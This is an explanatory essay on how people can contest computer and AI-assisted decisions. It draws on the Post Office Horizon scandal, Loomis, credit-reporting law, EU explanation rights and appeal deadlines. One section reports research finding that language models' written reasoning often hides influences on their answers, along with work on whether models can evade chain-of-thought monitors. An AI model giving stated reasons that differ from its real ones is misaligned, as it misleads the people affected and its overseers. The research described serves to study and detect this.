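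Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for challenging the presumption is low, and that once it is met, the side relying on the computer must prove its reliability, in a criminal trial to the criminal standard. But a defendant needs some evidence to raise the challenge, and the other side usually holds it. The 2022 briefing *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* calls the challenge "frequently" insurmountable when a substantial institution runs the system.

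From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon reported that money was missing, the Post Office held the subpostmasters liable and often prosecuted them. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) links the system's failures to more than 700 prosecutions. One defendant, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a court jailed her in 2010. Her lawyers had asked for records of Horizon's known errors but had not received them.

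Of the five kinds of evidence, the subpostmasters had little beyond the output, the shortfall on the screen. More than 500 of them sued together, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million trying to prevent that outcome, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

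The statute left out about 100 cases that the benefits department had prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports complaints that the department is slow to review them.

It is less certain that the presumption caused the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The Post Office also failed in its existing disclosure duties, and the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by insisting that Horizon was reliable. A prosecutor can defeat a better rule too by hiding an error log. Still, if the Post Office had needed to show that Horizon was reliable before using its figures, it would have had a reason to open the log.

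### Attempts to change the presumption

In early 2025, the British government asked for evidence on reforming the rule. The main argument for keeping it is that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down, a concern of the justice ministry reported in the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Almost any prosecution now includes a phone record or a bank statement.

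An amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti moved in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 tried to meet this concern. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces the text. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. Otherwise the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Only disputed evidence would have caused extra work. This seems a good answer to the ministry, although some defendants would no doubt dispute evidence to gain time. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts still function.

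Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record its worry about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to show in every case that a computer was working correctly. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which took effect on 5 October, leave the parts on hearsay and expert evidence unchanged. Procedural rules alone would in any case leave the presumption in place, as Arbuthnot complained.

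The presumption is also harder to defend for AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the government that neither the presumption nor section 69 suits such systems. An accounting program that reports a false shortfall is not working correctly, but the invented office's system could be perfectly calibrated, and so work as designed, while wrongly flagging 400 people in a month. A court that presumed the system was working correctly would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it had flagged a particular person correctly.

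A US proposal deals with this more directly. Draft Rule 707, in a report on the US Courts website (2025), would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

Police in England and Wales are also about to use AI on evidence. The average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, and a pilot will test tools that summarise such material for officers. The defence relies on those officers to identify what might help it. If a summary left out an error report, a defendant in Seema Misra's position might not know to ask for it.

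### State v. Loomis

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a case in which the defendant could not see the logic behind his risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it weighted his answers.

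The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record behind them, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. For future cases, it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the report to warn, among other things, that the method is secret and that some studies had found that such tools overrate the risk of minority offenders.

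This reasoning works for a mistake like the doubled wage, which a person can find in her own data, but not for one like the missing back pay, which nobody can find by checking whether the data are true. The warnings alert the judge to a possible flaw but give neither side a way to test for it.

Stewart counts Loomis among the claimants with no access to evidence. But Loomis had his scores and most of the data behind them, so partial access fits the study's definitions better. Reclassifying him would make the success rate among claimants without access 1 in 10. The case also shows that partial access helps little when any fault is in the scoring logic.

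### Disputing a credit file

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 puts the burden on the organisation that holds the data. People can see the information a credit bureau holds about them. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say so and name the bureau, and the person can then get a free copy of the report. If she disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, free of charge. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify.

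Because entries that are "impossible to verify" must be removed, missing evidence counts against whoever reported them. If a lender says that a woman missed a payment in 2023 but can no longer find the record, the entry has to go, even though she hasn't proved it wrong. Under a similar rule, the Post Office would have had to drop many of the shortfalls it claimed.

The right is useful in practice. In a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission found that about one consumer in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. Stewart classes the Act among laws that explain decisions without letting people test them. That is fair for the scoring formula, because a consumer receives only her score and the main factors behind it, but too harsh for the input data, which she can dispute.

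The investigation is the weak point because a credit bureau often asks the lender that supplied the disputed entry whether it is right, and the lender may check only the file that contains the mistake. In January 2025, the US consumer finance regulator sued Experian, one of the three large bureaus, alleging that its investigations were a sham.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even if they were not careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive changes the rules for cases where she lacks the evidence.

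If an insulin pump's software gives a patient a dangerous dose, she first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her hospital records and the pump's settings. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

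A further presumption applies to complex technology. If the manufacturer has disclosed its records and the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's preamble also counts a product as breaking a safety rule if it lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. This links the directive to the AI Act's duty to record events, once that duty takes effect for high-risk systems. A provider that left out this logging would then weaken its own defence.

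None of this helps the woman who lost her benefit, because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss and discrimination, and therefore most wrong decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. It is also aimed at manufacturers, not at offices that merely use the software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts order both providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

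### A record that an auditor can recompute

Even when an operator hands over its records, an auditor may be unable to repeat a language model's decision. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a record that avoids this problem because language models only supply arguments and a fixed formula determines the decision.

Their worked example is invented and concerns a faulty air-conditioning unit. The system has to decide whether the cause was a drifting sensor or a broken damper linkage. AI agents read the claim form, the machine's readings, the technician's note and a service bulletin, and write short arguments for or against each cause. Each argument cites its source and has a starting score between 0 and 1. The formula then updates the strength of every argument in repeated rounds:

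new strength = sig(starting score + 0.3 × strengths of supporting arguments − 0.3 × strengths of opposing arguments)

The function sig(*u*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. After ten rounds the numbers have settled. Each cause's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it, and the cause with the higher margin wins.

At first the sensor leads by 0.907 to 0.839. A human reviewer then notices that the service bulletin covers other serial numbers and rejects the argument based on it. She adds the technician's remark that a new sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's margin falls to −1.016, putting the damper ahead. The record keeps the sources, the arguments, the starting scores, the reviewer's name, and each change she made and her reason for it, including the argument she rejected. Years later, an auditor can check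 the result by putting the stored numbers through the formula, without running an AI model.

A record like this would be a real improvement for the claimant with back pay. It would list every argument the system considered, so she or a tribunal could see that none involved the lump sum, and the reviewer could add one that did.

The design has had only a partial trial. The working software handles one kind of decision on made-up data, and it overwrites an argument when someone edits it twice, although the design calls for a permanent history. The design also would not suit a system like the invented office's, where the score comes straight from the model and the auditor would still need version 3.1.

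Akhtar and Freeman stress that a decision can be easy to reconstruct and still be wrong. The starting scores are a weak point because the AI agent that writes an argument also scores it in the working software. Repeated evidence is another. In the air-conditioning example, two of the arguments for the sensor come from the same claim form. Leaving out either one cuts the sensor's first margin from 0.907 to roughly zero, so the damper would have won before any reviewer stepped in. A wage filed twice could produce two arguments against the woman in the benefits office, and the auditor's recalculation would still match the stored result exactly.

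## Explanations: what the affected person is told

Few people who lose a benefit or a loan will see a record like the one Akhtar and Freeman propose. They get a letter, which the operator writes after the decision. The operator chooses what goes into it and usually prefers the decision to stand. Such an explanation is the benefits office's own account of what it did, unlike a wage filing, which exists whether or not it suits the office and which the claimant can compare with her payslip. She can test the explanation only against something else she has.

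In an Austrian dispute, the explanation a customer received appeared to contradict the decision it was meant to explain. A mobile phone company refused the customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When CK asked how it had rated her, the agency sent her a score and replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, so the explanation alone gave her no grounds for complaint. A Viennese court saw clear signs that this information was incorrect, because the profile behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

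### Four kinds of explanation

A letter about an AI-assisted decision can contain up to four kinds of explanation. In the invented office, the woman with the doubled wage might read the following.

| Kind | Invented wording | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | "We use an automated system to select cases." | That software took part |
| Main reasons | "Your recorded income is too high." | Which subject to look into |
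| The AI's part beside the human | "The system flagged your case and a caseworker confirmed it." | That a person was involved, though not what she looked at |
| What would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) | "We would not have flagged you with a recorded income below 2,600." | A figure to compare with her own |

The experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed distinguished descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, from normative ones, which cover the rules and reasons that justify its decisions. Everything in the table is descriptive. A descriptive letter to the claimant with back pay could be entirely true, because the lump sum did raise her income. A normative letter would have to name the rule under which a lump sum counts, and a caseworker who tried to write it would find that there is no such rule.

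### What Article 15 of the GDPR requires

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. In CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU read those words as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be understandable, because the right exists so that the person can give their point of view and contest the decision. Sending them a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

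An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, the ranges within which people get the same value, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these, she or someone helping her could have checked the agency's account. The Court of Justice suggested instead that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

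The judges thus preferred an explanation that a layperson can follow to one that a specialist can verify. CK would understand a counterfactual, but without a right to rerun the system, such as Stewart proposes, she would have no direct way to check whether it was true. The ruling does give her some protection. It requires the explanation to be truthful, and the agency must explain why the profile it used differed from the one it showed her. Austria also may not apply its general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

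### Article 86 of the AI Act

An operator can try to avoid Article 15 by having a person approve each decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is harder to avoid, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person takes them. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, someone can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of such a decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt.

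The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the GDPR may therefore limit its effect. The article would still matter to the invented office's claimants if a court accepted that the caseworker had made a real decision, because the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR might then no longer apply.

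The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify hiring and benefits systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Until then, a claimant would struggle to show that Article 86 covers the system that flagged her.

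Nobody yet knows how much detail the courts will demand. The Polish newspaper site Dziennik.pl (2026) reads Article 86 as giving no automatic right to source code, but considers it inadequate to say only that the decision rested on a statistical model. BEUC, the consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, goes further. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, though Article 86 does not contain those words.

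### American reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, however, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant who has lived at one address for eleven years could read that without realising that the lender's file wrongly shows eleven months.

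### Three letters that comply and do not help

An operator could plausibly satisfy each rule and still leave the affected person with nothing to dispute. In the table, the claimant with back pay receives the two European letters, and an invented loan applicant receives the American one.

| Rule | Invented letter | What the reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | "We compared the income on your file with the limit for your household. If it had been 500 lower, our system would not have flagged you." | Whether the benefit rules count all of that income |
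| AI Act Article 86 | "An AI system estimated a high risk of overpayment from your income in March. A caseworker reviewed this estimate and confirmed it." | What the caseworker looked at, and for how long |
| Regulation B | "Principal reasons: length of employment; number of recent credit enquiries." | Which figures the lender used, and whether they are hers |

Each letter is accurate, easy to read and covers what the rule lists, though a strict court might want more. A welfare adviser who knew that back pay does not count would immediately see the problem in the first letter. The claimant, who did receive the money, would probably conclude that the office was right.

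### Four levels of contestability

Even an honest explanation may prove little. Freiesleben and colleagues rank the possible grounds for a challenge in four levels by strength and identify the highest level each kind of information can support.

| Level | What the person can show | What gets her there |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the fact itself | Evidence that the system neglected |
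| Epistemic contestability | The decision departs from what her true data warrant | Wrong input data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The system decides wrongly for some case close to hers | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The system's estimate is off for some case close to hers | LIME |

LIME and Anchors are standard tools for explaining complex models. Like counterfactual methods, they involve changing a person's data slightly and recording how the output changes. LIME fits a simple formula to the results, and Anchors searches for a few conditions that, when met, nearly always lead to the same decision.

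A counterfactual shows why these tools stop at the lower levels. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 2,000 and tells her, on request, that it would have accepted her with 2,010. She objects that two such similar people should get the same answer. If she is right, one of the two answers is wrong, but it may be the acceptance rather than her refusal. LIME proves even less. It might show that, for applicants with data like hers, a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment. That would mean the estimate is wrong for someone like her, but a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold, so every decision nearby could still be right. Most models make errors somewhere, and a bank will not reverse a refusal on that ground alone.

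### Evidence for the stronger levels

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the invented office trained its model 100 times in equally defensible ways, and 70 of the models flagged a claimant while 30 did not. If her data do warrant a flag, 30 models are wrong about her. If they do not, 70 are. Either way, a model produced like this has at least a 30 per cent chance of misjudging her. In general,

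chance of error ≥ min(share of models that flag her, share that do not)

The figure is useful because the claimant does not have to know the right answer. But doubt does not prove a mistake, and an adjudicator would have to decide how much doubt is too much to justify stopping someone's income. The figure also misses mistakes that all the models share. None of the 100 models would have a field for back pay, so all 100 could flag that claimant and the formula would give zero.

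A person has a stronger case when the input data were wrong. Once the woman with the doubled wage has proved her true income and the model no longer flags her, the office can uphold the original flag only by arguing that its own model is unreliable.

The claimant with back pay has to contest the decision with evidence it neglected, because her data are accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and handwritten notes. They prove that, with the best possible estimates, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, no model includes the new evidence, so the person has to convince somebody of how much it matters. This is hard for a loan applicant, because nobody can observe today whether she will repay, but easier for the benefits claimant, because the rule on back pay settles the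 question.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this. The right to give one's point of view could include submitting new evidence, and an explanation could include the disagreement among models. They accept that training many models and answering every submission would be expensive, but say that an operator that cannot support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. That argument is less convincing where the alternative is a caseworker who has thirty seconds per case.

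### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals help people much in challenging a decision, but they identify a case where one can be enough. A job applicant, Kenji, learns that the employer's system would have selected him if he were white and everything else were the same. He doesn't have to prove that he was the best candidate, because the decision should not have depended on his race.

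This does not contradict the four levels, because Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and ask only whether a decision matches the operator's own standards, whereas Huang and Grote ask whether the information justifies a review. Together, they suggest that a counterfactual is strong evidence that a decision was made for a forbidden reason, but weak evidence that an estimate was wrong.

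The difficulty is getting the right explanation. It may also be true that the system would have selected Kenji with one more year of experience, and an employer would much rather tell him that. Methods that search for the smallest change could also pick experience, depending on how they measure "smallest". Checking each protected characteristic separately would not be enough either, because a system might reject a woman of colour whom it would have accepted only as a white man. Three yes-or-no characteristics have 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations to test, and ten have 1,023. Huang and Grote, like Stewart, would let applicants run a limited number of their own tests, and they would add help from a case worker.

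A counterfactual can also point to evidence that the person already has. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not if he ate meat. The model has presumably picked up that vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. On the four-level scale, his diagnosis is neglected evidence. Without the counterfactual he might not have thought to mention it, though he also needed to know a fair amount about iron to see that it was relevant.

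### Experiments on explanations

Researchers have mostly tested explanations on people who use AI advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) asked participants to predict the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

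*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced blind acceptance of its answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. This fits the other results, since a description of a pricing model does not make a flat's price easier to check.

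There is less evidence about the people affected by these decisions. Schmude and colleagues summarise two experiments. In one, explanations made participants feel better informed but did not lead them to question the decision process. In the other, counterfactual explanations prompted challenges because they exposed inconsistencies in the system. The kind of explanation may account for the difference. If so, an office could reduce appeals by writing more reassuring letters, without correcting its errors.

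### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

Operators can now ask a language model to write the explanation, or to make the decision and explain it. The prose will be clear, but the stated reasons may not be those that produced the decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer. When they switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a claimant cannot take a detailed letter as a sign of honesty.

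In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then separately asked the reverse. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Stronger models may therefore rationalise much less often, at least on simple comparisons.

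*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) offers some reassurance for difficult tasks. It found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when they cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps. But deciding whether to flag a benefits claim may not require written steps, and a letter that a model writes after the decision is not part of the reasoning that led to it.

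Older explanation tools have a similar weakness. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, points out that tools such as LIME only approximate a complex model's reasoning, and he would limit full automation to models simple enough to trace. These limits make the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" hard to satisfy. An operator can at least test a letter before sending it. If the stated reason is income, it can rerun the case with a lower income. If the result does not change, income did not decide the case and the letter is misleading.

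### Accurate explanation, wrong data

A letter telling the woman with the doubled wage that she lost her benefit because of her income would pass that test. The office's file lists her income as 3,800, and the model flagged her for it but would not have done so at 1,900. The letter is faithful to the model even though the income figure is wrong.

Whether she discovers the error depends on which true explanation the office puts in the letter. If the letter gives only her income as the reason, she may assume that the limit is lower than she thought. If it states that the system would not have flagged her had her income been below 2,600, she will see that something is wrong, because she earns 1,900. But it might be equally true that the system would not have flagged her if she had two children, and a letter stating that would not reveal the error.

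Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Such errors are more or less random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals will reliably expose them. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct.

The Dun & Bradstreet judges treated the right to a copy of one's data as separate from the right to an explanation. The woman would have to request the copy separately, and she would have little reason to do so unless she already suspected a mistake.

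The office could save her the trouble by printing the data it already has in its log, such as "Two wage filings of 1,900 for March, same employer." She could spot the duplicate without knowing anything about the model, and with her payslip she could go straight to the second-strongest level of contestability. The same list might help the claimant with back pay, if it showed the lump sum as a separate item that an adviser could recognise. Listing the data works less well for inputs that people can't check from their own knowledge, such as a risk rating for their neighbourhood. For those, the letter would also have to name the source, so that the claimant knows whom to ask.

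## Time limits: when challenges close and decisions take effect

A letter that lists both wage filings helps the woman in the invented benefits office only if she can still appeal when it arrives and the office still has its log. Five periods matter to her. The notice period is how long the operator has to tell her about the decision. The filing period, or challenge window, is how long she has to dispute it, and the retention period is how long the operator must keep the evidence. Once she files, one limit may apply to the ruling and another to carrying it out.

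### Five clocks

The table compares four legal regimes. SNAP is the American food aid programme for people on low incomes, and Title VII is the federal law against discrimination at work. The Colorado row combines the Act passed by the Colorado General Assembly with the state's August draft rules, which the law firm Duane Morris (2026) summarises.

| Regime | Notice | Filing | Keeping evidence | Ruling | Carrying it out |
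|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | At least 10 days before a cut | 90 days | 3 years | 60 days from the request | 10 days, if benefits go up |
| Title VII | None | 180 days, or 300 where a state agency also enforces such a law | 1 year, or until the case ends if someone files | No limit, but the worker can ask to sue after 180 days | Up to the court |
| EU Digital Services Act | By the time the restriction starts | At least 6 months to complain to the platform | No set period for a single case | "Timely" for the platform, 90 days for an outside body (180 if highly complex) | "Without undue delay" for the platform, no duty after an outside ruling |
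| Colorado SB 26-189 | Within 30 days after the decision | No set period | 3 years | None in the Act, 45 days in the August draft | None in the Act |

Only SNAP has a number in every column, and it is the only one that gives people notice before the decision takes effect. In Colorado the letter can arrive a month afterwards. If the filing period started with the decision, an office with 30 days to send its letter could lawfully deliver it on the last day of a 30-day appeal period.

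Claimants also need time to get information. Under the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026), when a person asks through a link or by telephone, the company must immediately provide the system's name, its version and the sources of the person's data. If the request comes by e-mail or post, the company has ten business days. It must name each source, so a letter about a doubled wage would have to name the wage register.

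People can miss these deadlines without knowing about them, as happened in Michigan. From 2013 to 2015, the state unemployment agency's MiDAS software checked people's records for discrepancies and sent online questionnaires to those it flagged. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software treated the case as fraud. Many of the questionnaires, and of the notices that started the 30-day appeal period, went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these automated findings and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them.

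### A log that expires before the appeal

British claimants normally have one month to ask the government to reconsider a decision about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. If they have a good reason for the delay, they can ask up to 13 months after the decision. If the invented office adopted the same rule but deleted its logs after six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, a claimant could make a late request after the logs had been deleted.

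The woman with the doubled wage falls ill and doesn't appeal until the eighth month. By then her employer has corrected the register and the log is gone, so the office can reply that its figure matches her payslips and that something else must have caused the flag. She filed in time and told the truth, but she could lose unless the adjudicator treats the missing log as evidence against the office.

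Thirteen months of logs would not be enough either, because a three-month appeal that started on the last day would end after sixteen months. Keeping a case's records as soon as someone disputes it would take less storage than keeping all logs for longer. Title VII's rules likewise require employers to keep records for one year, which is 65 days longer than the longest filing period, and to keep the relevant records until the case is over if someone files a complaint.

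Colorado's Act requires records to be kept for three years but sets no deadline for requesting a review, so someone could ask after the records are gone. It also requires only records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as version numbers, changelogs and documentation of changes that reduce risk. An operator could keep all of these and still be unable to say what income it had on file for a particular person.

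### Stopping the payment before or after the hearing

The choice that matters most to a claimant is whether the decision takes effect while she disputes it. The US Supreme Court has considered this question in two benefits cases, under the constitutional rule that government may not take someone's property without due process of law.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged a procedure that let the city stop their welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. An eligible recipient who loses welfare may lack "the very means by which to live while he waits", and searching for food and rent money makes it harder to fight the decision. The recipient had to receive timely notice with reasons and be able to speak, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the hearing did not have to resemble a trial. An impartial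 person had to decide on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result.

Justice Hugo Black dissented. He expected that some people who kept their payments would not be entitled to them and could never repay the money. He also predicted that agencies would investigate applicants longer before granting aid, which would leave other people in need waiting.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 he answered a questionnaire about his health, and a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won. Instead he sued, arguing that the hearing had to come first. The Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

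1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court thought Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. It considered the risk of error lower because the decision rested mainly on written medical reports, and he could see the file and respond to it before payments stopped. Holding hearings for everyone and continuing payments in the meantime would also have been expensive.

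Eldridge's side could point to a high overturn rate, but the Court noted that the rate ranged from 58.6 per cent to 3.3 per cent depending on how one counted, and doubted that such statistics measure fairness. The invented office's rate also depends on the count. Its appeals overturn 52 per cent of the flags that are appealed but only 5.2 per cent of all flags, although 20 per cent of all flags are wrong.

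If the office were American and its benefit depended on need, *Goldberg* would probably require a hearing before payments stopped. The office might also fail the *Mathews* test, because its claimants learn of the flag only after they lose the money, while Eldridge could answer the agency's findings beforehand. These rulings bind only government, so an employer or a platform can usually act before giving anyone a hearing.

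### What it costs to pay during an appeal

Suppose an appeal to the invented office takes three months and the office keeps paying all 200 appellants 800 a month in the meantime. Each receives 2,400. The 120 who were entitled to the benefit receive 288,000 in total, and the 80 who were not receive 192,000. If the office stopped payments during appeals, it would save the 192,000 but also withhold 288,000 from people entitled to it.

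The office can try to recover money from people who lose their appeals. But 24 of the 120 people with a good case lose, so the office would demand 57,600 from people who were entitled to it. SNAP has the same weakness, because a household that asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect normally keeps its benefits in the meantime but owes the difference if it loses.

Whether continued payment is worthwhile also depends on who appeals. Someone who knows that the office is right has little reason to appeal now, but three months' money would give her one. Let *E* be the amount paid to entitled people and *N* the amount paid to the others. If withholding one unit from an entitled person does as much harm as wrongly paying out *w* units, the office should pay when

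*wE* > *N*, or *w* > *N* ÷ *E*.

| Who appeals | Paid to entitled people | Paid to others | Paying is better if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 wrongly flagged, 80 rightly | 288,000 | 192,000 | 0.67 |
| 200 wrongly flagged, 400 rightly | 480,000 | 960,000 | 2 |
| All 400 wrongly flagged, all 1,600 rightly | 960,000 | 3,840,000 | 4 |

In the first row the office should pay even if it ignores hardship (*w* = 1). In the last row it should pay only if it counts the loss of an entitled person's income as more than four times as bad as an equal overpayment. That isn't an extreme view when a household could lose its home. But in the last row a caseworker would also receive 2,000 appeals a month, with time to read about 200 properly.

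The office could discourage empty appeals by continuing payments only for people who send some evidence, such as a payslip or a letter about back pay. Deciding appeals in one month instead of three would help even more, because it would cut every sum in the table by two-thirds.

### Colorado's disputed pause

Colorado's August draft would have required companies to suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, during the human review. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the draft also required this pause while a company corrected wrong data. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, supported the draft's response times but argued that the Act gave the department no authority to require a pause. October's interim draft still called for a pause, where possible, while data are corrected, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

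The words "where possible" matter because a pause helps only people who already have something to lose. In the August draft's example, a bank tells a customer it will send her credit card debt to a collection agency on a stated date. The bank can easily wait 45 days. But if an employer's system rejects an applicant, she has no job to keep in the meantime, so the employer would have to hold the vacancy open to protect her. A short deadline for the ruling helps people in her position more than a pause does.

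### Purchases made by AI agents

AI agents can already pay for data or computing with a single transfer that is instant and final. This works poorly for flights, because the buyer may cancel or the airline may fail to issue the ticket. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes holding the money in escrow, in a blockchain program that pays out only under fixed rules. The purchase takes effect for the buyer when the money leaves her account, but the seller has to wait to be paid.

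Suppose an agent buys a ticket under this design, and the airline will hold the seat until 18:00.

1. The airline's offer states the price and every deadline.
2. The agent signs, and the fare moves into escrow.
3. The airline issues the ticket by 17:53.
4. The operator, the company that runs the protocol, sends the escrow a signed receipt for the ticket, and the escrow pays the airline, less a fee.
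5. If the escrow has not paid the airline by 17:59, the buyer can take the money back.

The three deadlines, 17:53, 17:59 and 18:00, must come in this order, or the airline could issue a ticket just as the buyer reclaims the fare. The gap between the first two gives the operator time to send its instruction and the blockchain time to record it, plus 30 seconds for differences between clocks. Mohammadkhani and his colleagues put this margin at under five minutes. If the operator still misses the escrow deadline after the airline has issued a ticket, the operator must pay the airline from its own money.

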